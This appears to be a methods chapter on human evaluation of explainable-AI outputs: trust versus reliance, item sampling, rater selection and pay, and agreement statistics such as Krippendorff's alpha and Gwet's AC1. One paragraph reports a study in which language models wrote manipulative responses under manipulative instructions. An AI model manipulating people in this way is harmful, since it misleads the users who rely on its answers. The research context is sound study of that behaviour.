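*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared trust with performance. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either listed the main ingredients it had recognised or showed four similar meals. The 65 people in the main group saw both kinds of explanation. After every four questions, they rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

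| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they were then worse at catching its errors. An evaluator who chose between the two kinds of explanation by trust would have picked the one that misled people more often. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

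Trust and performance sometimes rose together, though. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that trust ratings should complement performance measures, not replace them.

How much people said they trusted the AI also depended on what they were doing at the time. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and they trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals. So did nine of the eleven people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's decisions and thinking aloud both made people study the explanations more closely. An evaluator should therefore ask about trust while people are doing the task the system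 is meant for.

### Reliance on language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how people rely on answers that ChatGPT and a similar tool produced in mid-2024. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw a right or wrong answer from a model, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

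| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. They had this effect even though people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered them.

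People who saw only the model's answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer without help, so the percentages overstate how much they relied on the model. Comparisons between the rows are safer because every row has the same problem.

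Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding an explanation raised the mean rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. An evaluator could not have told from these ratings that half of the answers were wrong.

People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. For example, one claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. With only three examples, it is hard to say how general this effect is.

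### Measuring usefulness instead

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend that most studies stop measuring trust. They argue that researchers began linking explanations to trust because developers wanted people to adopt their systems. An explanation designed to increase trust may hide a system's limits, and so produce more trust than experience with the system would justify. They think trust should grow as people use a system that works.

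They propose measuring whether an explanation helps people do something. The evaluator can compare four results on the same task:

- people working alone
- the system working alone
- people who see the system's predictions
- people who see the predictions and the explanations

The difference between the last two shows what the explanations add. The other two give context, since explanations can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the system's own. The task depends on the user. A developer might have to work out why a classifier made a particular mistake, while someone else might have to pick the better of two classifiers.

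This is a better test of an explanation than a trust rating, and the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows why. But it doesn't measure whether people will choose to use the system. Participants in an experiment have to look at the system's predictions, while people at work can ignore the system or stop using it, and even a useful explanation can't help them if they don't read it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to a system and follow its advice.

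A trust question also helps evaluators interpret behaviour. Two people may both accept 90% of a classifier's labels, one because they are confident in it and the other because they have no time to check. If the second person reports high distrust, their acceptance may not last once they have time to check. A trust question can also reveal that trust has risen without any improvement in performance, as Fernandes and colleagues found when they added summaries of a model's reasoning.

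For these purposes, the evaluator can ask how much people trust individual predictions, some right and some wrong, without revealing which are which, and record what people do with each one. A questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores can come at the end. Davis and colleagues would use trust measures only in long-term studies of whole systems in real use, where people have had time to learn how often the system is right.

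## Choosing items, raters and the order of questions

The evaluator needs items on which a careful rater would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another. If every item has a correct label and a true explanation that supports it, raters who approve of everything will give the same answers as careful raters, however well the questions are worded.

### Right and wrong labels

Many evaluators keep only the items that the classifier labelled correctly. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) did so for written explanations of answers about images, and *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) followed the same procedure. Without wrong labels, the evaluator can't measure how well raters tell wrong labels from correct ones.

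Useless explanations can also look good if the sample contains only items the classifier labelled correctly, because people can often guess a correct label by reading the text. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed people newsgroup posts with ten words highlighted and asked them to guess whether a classifier had labelled each post "Christianity" or "atheism". When the classifier was right, people guessed its label 73% of the time from the words that mattered most to it and 66% of the time from random words. When it was wrong, the figures were 74% and 51%. The problem depends on the task, since for film reviews the real explanations beat the random ones by about 35 percentage points whether the classifier was right or wrong.

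In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the share of people who followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so there was no sign that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. An evaluator who had tested only right advice would have missed this and reported that the explanations worked.

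Some wrong labels are much easier to spot than others. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), the wrong bird names that users most often failed to reject were those of similar species, such as "Western Gull" for a California gull. A sample needs both wrong labels that are close to correct and obvious errors, and the evaluator should report the proportion of each.

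### Filling the eight combinations

Label correctness, validity and support together allow eight combinations of yes and no. For the dolphin, four statements produce them all when each is paired with both labels:

- "breathes air through lungs" (true, favours "mammal")
- "lives in the sea and has fins" (true, favours "fish")
- "has thick fur" (false, favours "mammal")
- "breathes with gills" (false, favours "fish")

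No rater should see more than one of the eight items, because someone who has already judged the dolphin will remember it.

Some combinations of label correctness, validity and support are rare in real classifier output. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, wanted bird photographs with every pairing of right or wrong label and correct or incorrect explanation, but their classifier had mislabelled only 255 of 1,864 candidate images. Several researchers judged the explanations independently, dropped those they could not agree on, and kept ten examples of each pairing for each type of explanation. They counted a written explanation as correct if it fitted a bird guide's description of the *predicted* species. This definition mixes validity with support, because a sentence that is true of the bird in the picture but not of the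 predicted species counts as incorrect. To fill all eight combinations, researchers have to judge validity and support separately.

If a combination stays empty, the evaluator can write or edit statements to fill it. Ratings of these items show whether raters can distinguish a statement's truth from its support for the label, but they are not evidence about the system, because the system did not produce the statements. The evaluator also cannot use items sorted by support to estimate how often the system's explanations support their labels, because the sorting fixed that share in advance. For that estimate, the evaluator needs a random sample of the system's explanations, drawn separately for right and wrong labels.

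The evaluator then weights the two results by how often the classifier is right and wrong in ordinary use. Suppose raters find that 90% of explanations support their label when the label is right and 60% when it is wrong. If half the sampled labels are wrong, the plain average is 75%. If the classifier is right 80% of the time in ordinary use, the rate for users would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%.

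### Control items

A rating of 3.8 out of 5 means little without knowing what a bad explanation would score. Random explanations, such as Nguyen's random words, provide a low baseline. Explanations taken from other inputs are a harder test because they are as fluent as the real ones. Raters should say that an explanation from an input with a different label doesn't support the label. Using one from an input with the same label shows whether the system explains particular inputs or writes all-purpose sentences. Kayser and colleagues criticize an existing dataset for such sentences. For example, it explains the answer "surfing" with "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard", which anyone could have guessed without the picture.

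Explanations written by people show how high scores can realistically go. Kayser and colleagues had each rater judge a human explanation and a model's explanation for the same image, without telling them which was which. The human explanations averaged 79.3 out of 100 and the best model's averaged 68.5, so that model was closer to the realistic maximum than its score alone suggests.

Control explanations should be clearly worse than the real ones, because even attentive raters may fail to mark down a slightly damaged explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from charts with highlighted regions. The highlights overlapped the region the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The result for 85% was inconclusive.

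### When raters disagree with the label

A rater who knows that dolphins are mammals may reject any explanation for the label "fish", even one that supports the label. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to avoid bias against an explanation when they disagreed with the predicted label. Researchers have three usual remedies, and each changes what the ratings can show.

One option is to have the model explain the known correct label instead of its own prediction. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with GPT-3, which let them use a random sample of questions, including hard ones. But GPT-3 by itself answered only 51% of the common-sense questions and 46% of the inference questions correctly, so about half of the explanations were for answers it would not have given. The ratings measure how well GPT-3 can justify correct answers, but users may also see explanations of its wrong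 answers, and the ratings don't measure how persuasive those are.

Another remedy is to tell raters to assume that the label is right. Wiegreffe and colleagues added this instruction because some of the "correct" answers were debatable, and they also hid the alternative answers. With a classifier's own predictions, the instruction allows wrong labels to stay in the sample. However, a rater who assumes that the dolphin is a fish may conclude that it has gills, which makes the validity rating unreliable. A trust question also makes no sense if raters must assume that the label is right. The instruction is therefore suitable only for the support question.

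The third remedy is to keep only correct predictions. Kayser and colleagues did this, and also had raters answer each question themselves and discarded the ratings of those who got it wrong, so every remaining rating came from someone who agreed with the model. That removes the disagreement, but Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that it may make explanations look better than they are. Keeping only correct predictions also means that raters judge different models on different items, and a weak model's correct answers may be mostly the easy ones. Using only items that every model got right would limit the comparison to what the weakest model could answer. Kayser and colleagues compromised by shuffling the items once and, for each model, taking the first 300 it answered correctly.

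They also calculated an overall score that counts an explanation of a wrong answer as 0, so the score partly measures accuracy. On questions about film scenes, the gap between two models grew from 12 points for the explanations alone to 25 points overall.

Asking which label the explanation justifies, before revealing the prediction, avoids most of these problems and keeps the wrong predictions in the sample.

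### The order of the questions

Earlier answers can influence later ones. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, asked people to rate restaurant reviews on five criteria, such as coherence and readability. Some tasks covered one criterion and others all five. The average ratings were almost identical, but the variance among one person's five ratings of the same review was 0.538 in the separate tasks and 0.338 in the combined task. Ito and Kashima attribute the lower variance to the halo effect. Some of the difference may instead have arisen because the separate tasks ran on different days and people's standards shifted between them.

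Adding items to a rating form doesn't add a proportional amount of information either. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), experts scored ten AI products on nine criteria, and eight of the criteria correlated with the total at 0.93 or more. The researchers suspect a halo effect and recommend separate sessions or specialist panels, but the scores may also correlate because good products are good at most things.

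The layout of questions can change the answers even when there are only two questions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. With both questions on one screen, people marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. The share was 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging the same tweets for offensive language. The true share is unknown, so the experiment can't identify the best layout, but it shows that results from different layouts are not comparable. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which opinion questions were more sensitive to such effects than factual ones, so trust ratings are probably more at risk than validity ratings.

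| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All questions on one screen | Fast and cheap | Raters can fit every answer to one overall impression |
| Separate screens, with validity before the label appears | The predicted label can't affect the validity answer | The validity answer can still affect later ones |
| One question for all items, then the next question | More time passes between answers about the same item | Raters see each item repeatedly and get tired |
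| Different raters for each question | No answer can affect another | No comparison within a person, and a higher cost |

The loss in the last row is serious if the evaluator wants to understand disagreement. Suppose 60% of one group call a statement true and 60% of another group say that it supports the label. The evaluator can't tell whether the people who doubted the statement would also have denied that it supports the label. Separate ratings can also cost more. Ito and Kashima paid 2 cents for one criterion and 5 cents for all five together, which is half the price of five separate ratings.

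For most evaluations, asking the questions on separate screens, with validity first, is a good compromise. A small extra group of raters who answer only one of the questions can show how much the other questions affect the answers to it.

The order of the items also affects ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Giving each rater a different random order stops such runs from always affecting the same items.

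### Within-person and between-person comparisons

An evaluator who compares two explanation methods can show both to the same people or each to a separate group. If the same people rate both, a generous rater raises both averages and the generosity cancels out, which doesn't happen with separate groups. If generosity varies between people as much as the chance error in each person's average, separate groups need four times as many people in total for the same precision, although each person rates half as many explanations.

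Raters who see both methods may, however, work out what the experiment is about, or judge one method by the standard set by the other. For this reason, Kayser and colleagues had raters evaluate one model at a time. Many studies combine the designs. In the final experiment of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, each person saw only one type of explanation, or none, but everyone saw both right and wrong advice. Combining the designs this way is usually best, because calculating a rater's sensitivity requires their answers to both right and wrong labels.

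### Lay and expert raters

Raters should resemble the future users if the study tests whether an explanation will persuade or mislead those users. To judge whether an explanation is true, raters need enough knowledge of the subject.

The two kinds of rater respond differently. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people explanations for a classifier that read either familiar digits or unfamiliar ones in the Kannada script. Unfamiliarity changed how correct people thought the classifications were, how helpful they found the explanations and how long they took. Experience with AI can also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before seeing an AI suggestion. When their choice was correct and the suggestion was wrong, written explanations were the most misleading type for people without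 AI experience, who switched 73.3% of the time. Bar charts were the most misleading for people with experience, who switched 59.0% of the time.

A short test measures expertise better than a job title does. Morrison and colleagues had participants identify three easy and three hard birds before the main task and used the scores to separate experts from non-experts.

### Instructions, tests and pay

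Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers filter workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that clients accepted. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked workers to mark the words that supported a label and warned that they would reject blank answers. On common-sense questions, about 17% of answers were blank among workers with approval rates above 80%, compared with about 1.7% among those above 95%. But careless work, such as marking only the first word, appeared at every level, so filtering by approval rate isn't enough to exclude it.

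Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, required raters to have an approval rate of 98% but got a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.139 for ratings of how informative and clear explanations were. They then hired graduate students, trained them with examples of low, moderate and high quality, and accepted those who answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly. Alpha rose to 0.721. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the people, the training and the test. Trained raters may also agree partly because they have learned the researchers' own standard, a drawback if the evaluator wants to know what ordinary users think.

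Instructions can change which explanation method scores higher. Chiang and Lee compared automatic explanations of film-review labels with the words that people had marked. When people marked parts "critical for predicting" the sentiment, the Gradient method matched their choices better than the Integrated Gradient method (0.42 against 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance). When people marked words whose removal would make them less confident of the sentiment, Integrated Gradient scored higher, by 0.47 to 0.42. This more precise instruction also produced the highest agreement among raters for the film reviews, but not for the common-sense questions. Worked examples affected how many words people marked but did not raise agreement. Evaluators should therefore publish their instructions in full and use examples that cover every combination of answers.

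Qualification tests can exclude many people. For *WANLI* (2022), a dataset of sentence pairs, 69 of 300 candidates passed. Wiegreffe and colleagues set their pass mark at the median score of the first 17 candidates, which was 11 out of 18. A test for the dolphin task should include a true statement beside a wrong label, and a false statement that would support its label if it were true. Nguyen also put wrong predictions among the test questions, so that workers would understand they had to guess the classifier's label, not the true one.

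Attention checks continue to test raters during the main task. One in five of Nguyen's questions was a check with an obvious answer, and Nguyen removed a few checks that proved unsuitable in the pilot. "This photograph shows a bicycle" is a fair check when the photograph shows a dolphin, but "Dolphins have lungs" is unfair because a careful rater may not know whether it is true. Trust questions can't serve as checks because they have no correct answer.

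The evaluator should set the rules for excluding raters in advance. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the ratings of anyone whose removal substantially improved alpha, and *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) hired new raters when alpha fell below 0.3. These rules catch careless raters, but they can also remove someone with a reasonable minority view, and they raise the reported agreement.

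Payment per item rewards speed, so the rate has to allow for careful work. Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed for $15 an hour and checked the rate against raters' median time. Their detailed rating form took about a minute and paid 25 cents. The students in Huang and colleagues' study took two minutes per explanation. The *WANLI* researchers paid even for careless work that they later discarded, which is fairer to raters whom a check wrongly flags.

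### A sample rating sheet and budget

This illustration uses a photograph of a dolphin with the predicted label "fish" and the explanation "lives in the sea and has fins". The instructions tell raters to answer from their own knowledge. No answer is preselected, and raters can't return to an earlier screen.

| Screen | What the rater sees | Question | Possible answers | A careful rater's answer |
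|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph | Is this statement true? "This animal lives in the sea." | True, false, cannot tell, not a factual claim | True |
| 1 | Photograph | Is this statement true? "This animal has fins." | True, false, cannot tell, not a factual claim | True |
| 2 | No photograph or predicted label | Suppose an animal lives in the sea and has fins. Which label would that be a reason to choose? | Mammal, fish, neither | Fish |
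| 3 | Photograph and the label "fish" | Is "fish" the right label for this animal? | Yes, no | No |
| 3 | Photograph and the label "fish" | How sure are you of your answer? | 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain) | 5 |
| 4 | Photograph, label and explanation | How much information does the explanation add to the label? | None, a little, enough, too much | A little |
| 4 | Photograph, label and explanation | Would you use this label in a children's guide to sea animals without checking it? | 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly) | 1 |

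After the last item, raters fill in a trust questionnaire about the whole system.

The 200 items could be 100 random explanations from the classifier (50 for right labels and 50 for wrong ones), ten items for each of the eight combinations, and 20 controls. With five raters per item, 25 people would rate 40 items each. The hourly pay, times, pass rate and platform fee below are assumptions, not current market prices.

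| Expense | Calculation | Hours | Cost at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | 50 candidates × 15 minutes | 12.5 | $225 |
| Instructions and practice | 25 raters × 12 minutes | 5.0 | $90 |
| Ratings | 200 items × 5 raters × 2 minutes | 33.3 | $600 |
| Attention checks | 25 raters × 4 checks × 2 minutes | 3.3 | $60 |
| Trust questionnaire | 25 raters × 6 minutes | 2.5 | $45 |
| Replacing excluded ratings | 100 ratings × 2 minutes | 3.3 | $60 |
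| Platform fee | 30% of $1,080 | | $324 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **$1,404** |

After passing the test, each rater works for about an hour and three quarters, preferably split into two sessions. The budget assumes that half the candidates pass. At *WANLI*'s pass rate, the evaluator would have to test about 109 people, and the test would cost about $490 instead of $225. The budget does not include the researchers' time for sorting explanations into combinations.

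With 50 random items with right labels and 50 with wrong ones, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in each group. Samples of this size can detect a large difference in support between the groups, but not a small one. To measure how much the explanations influence the label judgements, the evaluator could have five other people per item answer only the label question for these 100 items. At 20 seconds an answer, this would add about $50 before fees.

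## Measuring agreement and testing whether the ratings are separate

Before drawing conclusions from the ratings, an evaluator has to check that different raters give similar answers to the same question, and that the answers to different questions reflect different judgements instead of one general impression.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who say "yes" to nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither has looked at the items. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

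alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

With two raters and a yes/no question, the observed disagreement is the share of items on which they differ. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from both raters' combined answers would differ.

Suppose two raters judge ten explanations and agree on eight. In case A, they both say "yes" to all eight. In case B, they both say "yes" to four of the eight and "no" to the other four.

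| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 8 | 4 |
| Both say "no" | 0 | 4 |
| Raters differ | 2 | 2 |
| All 20 answers | 18 yes, 2 no | 10 yes, 10 no |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 2 × 18/20 × 2/19 = 0.189 | 2 × 10/20 × 10/19 = 0.526 |
| Alpha | 1 − 0.20/0.189 = −0.06 | 1 − 0.20/0.526 = 0.62 |

Agreement is 80% in both cases, but in case A, whenever one rater said "no", the other said "yes". The case A ratings therefore give no evidence that the two raters can recognise the same bad explanation. In case B, eight of the ten "no" answers matched a "no" from the other rater.

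Alpha is unstable when one answer is rare. If the two "no" answers in case A had been about the same explanation, alpha would have been 1 instead of −0.06. An evaluator should therefore report a confidence interval with alpha.

Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, a common version weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a disagreement between a 1 and a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement between a 1 and a 2.

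### Questions that nearly every item passes

Validity ratings often look like case A, because most statements a modern system produces are true. An alpha near zero may mean that the raters guessed, or that the sample had too few false statements to test them. Wiegreffe and colleagues had the same problem with ratings of grammar. Raters found nearly all of GPT-3's explanations for common-sense questions grammatical, yet alpha was −0.01.

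In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five social science students with a background in European affairs checked AI-written answers for an Icelandic information service about the European Union. Eighty-two of the answers had more than one reviewer.

| Yes/no criterion | Agreement | Alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
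| Sources are relevant | 75.6% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Factually accurate | 75.6% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 77.2% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| No hallucinations | 73.5% | −0.14 | 0.66 |

Agreement hardly varies between the rows, but alpha falls from 0.52 to below zero. Einarsson and colleagues therefore relied on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. If *p* is the share of "yes" answers, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gets smaller as the answers become more lopsided. It then calculates:

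AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.76 for case A and 0.60 for case B. Researchers use AC1 when nearly all answers fall into one category and they don't want a few disagreements to bring the coefficient close to zero.

AC1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each say "yes" at random to 90% of the items would agree on about 82% of them and get an AC1 of 0.78. Across the whole study, the reviewers judged about 84% of answers free of hallucinations and agreed on 73.5% of the answers. Two people who passed 84% at random would agree on 73%. The low alpha therefore seems less misleading here, since there is little evidence that different reviewers noticed the same hallucinations.

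AC1 is the more suitable coefficient for estimating how often a second rater would give the same answer, while alpha is more suitable for checking whether raters pick out the same false statements, which is usually the purpose of a validity question. The safest option is to report both, along with the raw agreement and the share of "yes" answers.

A better solution is to include more false statements, such as those written to fill the eight combinations of label correctness, validity and support, so that the ratings vary enough for alpha to be informative. The evaluator should calculate alpha separately for these items and for the random sample, because a high alpha on deliberately varied items doesn't mean that raters agree about the system's usual output.

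A low alpha can also reflect real ambiguity. In Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), *But what is your honest answer?*, three people per question ranked responses by how manipulative they were. Alpha was only 0.23, although 77% of the ratings ranked the response a model had written under manipulative instructions as more manipulative than the ordinary one. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the low alpha to both the lopsided ratings and the subtlety of the manipulation. They rely on the overall direction of the ratings rather than the ratings of any single response. This is reasonable because averaging over many items removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

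### Combining several people's ratings

Most evaluations reduce the ratings of each item to one figure, and each way of doing so treats disagreement differently.

Taking a majority vote assumes that the minority is mistaken. This works well if the question has a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But when reasonable people differ, a majority vote hides their disagreement. If 60% of people would accept each of 100 explanations, a vote among enough raters would pass all 100.

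The acceptance rate also depends heavily on how many raters must accept an explanation. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, all three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's common-sense explanations, while at least two of the three accepted 77.9%. For natural language inference, the figures were 31.5% and 51.0%.

A mean preserves some of the disagreement among raters. If three of five say "yes", the item scores 0.6. But on a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 3 could come from five ratings of 3 or from ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Using the mean also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

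Forms with follow-up questions need a rule for handling missing ratings. On the two-step form used by Chen and colleagues, a rater who says that an explanation does not justify the answer skips the information rating. If the other two raters each give a 3, the mean is 3 if the missing rating is left out and 2 if it counts as 0.

Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, and averaging across raters increases it. If single ratings have reliability *r*, the mean of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Alpha is a reasonable estimate of *r*. With an alpha of 0.3, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.56 and the mean of five has 0.68.

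Mixed-effects models keep every individual rating. For an ordered scale, the model assumes that each rating comes from a position on a hidden continuous scale:

position = effect of the explanation type + item effect + rater effect + chance

Thresholds divide this scale into the available answers. If the possible answers are 1 to 5, a rater answers 4 when the position lies between the third and fourth thresholds. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps don't have to be equal. It also adjusts for strict raters, so their low scores count less against the items they judged. It treats any remaining disagreement as chance, so it can't separate careless answers from sensible minority views.

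Such a model also avoids treating repeated ratings as independent evidence. If five people rate each of 100 explanations, and ratings of the same explanation correlate at 0.4, the 500 ratings estimate the average rating only as precisely as about 192 independent ratings would (500 / (1 + 4 × 0.4)).

*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022) used a mixed-effects model to analyse how long people took to judge a system's answers. The model accounted for differences among raters, the position of the question, the two phases of recruitment and whether the rater had done an earlier task. Time is continuous, so the model needed no thresholds, but the same sources of variation affect ratings.

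### Seven ratings of the same explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues collected ratings on more properties of explanations than most studies do. They took 250 explanations from each of five sources. GPT-3 wrote two of the sets, one for common-sense questions and one for natural language inference. People wrote the other three, which came from the datasets CoS-E and ECQA for common-sense questions and e-SNLI for inference.

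Three raters judged each explanation. They first saw it alone and said how factual it was, with "need more information to judge" as an option, and whether it was grammatical. The factuality response produced two ratings, one for factuality and one for generality, which is whether raters could judge the statement without its context. Raters then saw the question and the answer, and said whether the explanation added new information, whether that information helped justify the answer, and whether there was enough of it. A separate run of the study produced the seventh rating, whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

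Alpha pooled across all the rating questions was 0.48 for the common-sense questions and 0.31 for inference. Pooling can make agreement look better than it is. If raters agreed only that explanations are usually grammatical and rarely informative, the pooled alpha would still be positive. The table therefore gives alpha for each rating question, based on GPT-3's explanations, and the question's rank correlation with overall acceptability, based on all five sources.

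| Rating | Correlation with acceptability | Alpha, common sense | Alpha, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Support for the label | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| New information | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Acceptability | | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that no single property fully explains which explanations people accept. The low correlations suggest that acceptability, factuality and support are quite different, but low agreement between raters, as measured by alpha, could also explain them. Raters hardly agreed on whether explanations gave new information, so those ratings could not have correlated strongly with anything.

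The form may also have lowered the correlation between support and acceptability for the common-sense questions, because raters skipped the support question if an explanation added nothing new. This left out restatements of the answer, which would probably have scored badly on both. For inference, raters always answered the support question.

The averages for each source are more informative because they combine hundreds of ratings and are much less noisy. The scale runs from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

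| Source of explanations | Grammar | Factuality | Support | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, common sense | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E, common sense | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| ECQA, common sense | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, inference | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI, inference | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Raters thought the ECQA explanations supported the answer at least as well as GPT-3's did, but found them much less acceptable. The poor grammar of the ECQA explanations may be one reason. Another may be that they often seemed too long, because they also argue against the wrong answers, which the form did not show. Either way, this comparison is better evidence that support and acceptability are separate than the correlation of 0.22 between them.

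### Correcting correlations for noise

A standard formula estimates what the correlation between two ratings would be without noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose validity and support correlate at 0.45, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. Correcting for unreliability means dividing 0.45 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.6, which is 0.55, and this gives a correlation of 0.82. Two ratings that looked only loosely related may therefore be largely the same judgement.

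Correcting for unreliability with the common-sense alphas raises the correlation of acceptability with support in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues from 0.22 to 0.62, and its correlation with factuality from 0.17 to 0.57. With the inference alphas, the corrected correlation with support is 1.5, which is impossible, because dividing by a reliability close to zero greatly magnifies small errors. The corrected figures are also rough because the correlations cover all five sources, while each set of alphas covers only one. Still, they show that the original correlations don't prove that the judgements are separate.

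The formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, which is usually false when the same rater answers both questions. A generous rater will rate both too high, and so will one who misreads the explanation in a flattering way. Suppose that truth and support are unrelated across a set of explanations, but raters' general impressions produce a correlation of 0.3 between the two answers (a halo effect). With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula raises this spurious correlation to 0.55.

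*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) shows this problem. In the study, 200 online workers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, with ten workers for each statement. They rated overall truthfulness and then seven dimensions: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness and informativeness. Alpha was between 0.02 and 0.08, so individual workers hardly agreed on any of the ratings. Yet when the ten ratings of each statement were averaged, correctness and overall truthfulness correlated at 0.86 for the American statements.

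Even at an alpha of 0.08, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of only about 0.47. If the errors were independent, the expected correlation between two such averages would be at most 0.47. The observed correlation is much higher, most likely because the same ten people gave both ratings. If several of them happened to like a statement's speaker, both of its averages would go up.

An evaluator can avoid this by correlating one rater's validity answers with another rater's support answers for the same explanations, so that one person's mood or misreading can't affect both. If validity and support correlate at 0.5 within raters but at 0.1 between raters, much of the within-rater correlation probably comes from the raters rather than the explanations. The correction for noise is appropriate for the between-rater correlation, provided the reliabilities aren't too low. Collecting the two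 answers from separate groups has the same advantage.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis identifies a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many questions. If three questions about truth correlate strongly with each other but weakly with three questions about support, the analysis will produce two factors. A question's loading on a factor measures how closely the two are related.

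Factor analysis needs several questions for each judgement, because one question for each of the four judgements gives only six correlations, too few to test for more than one factor.

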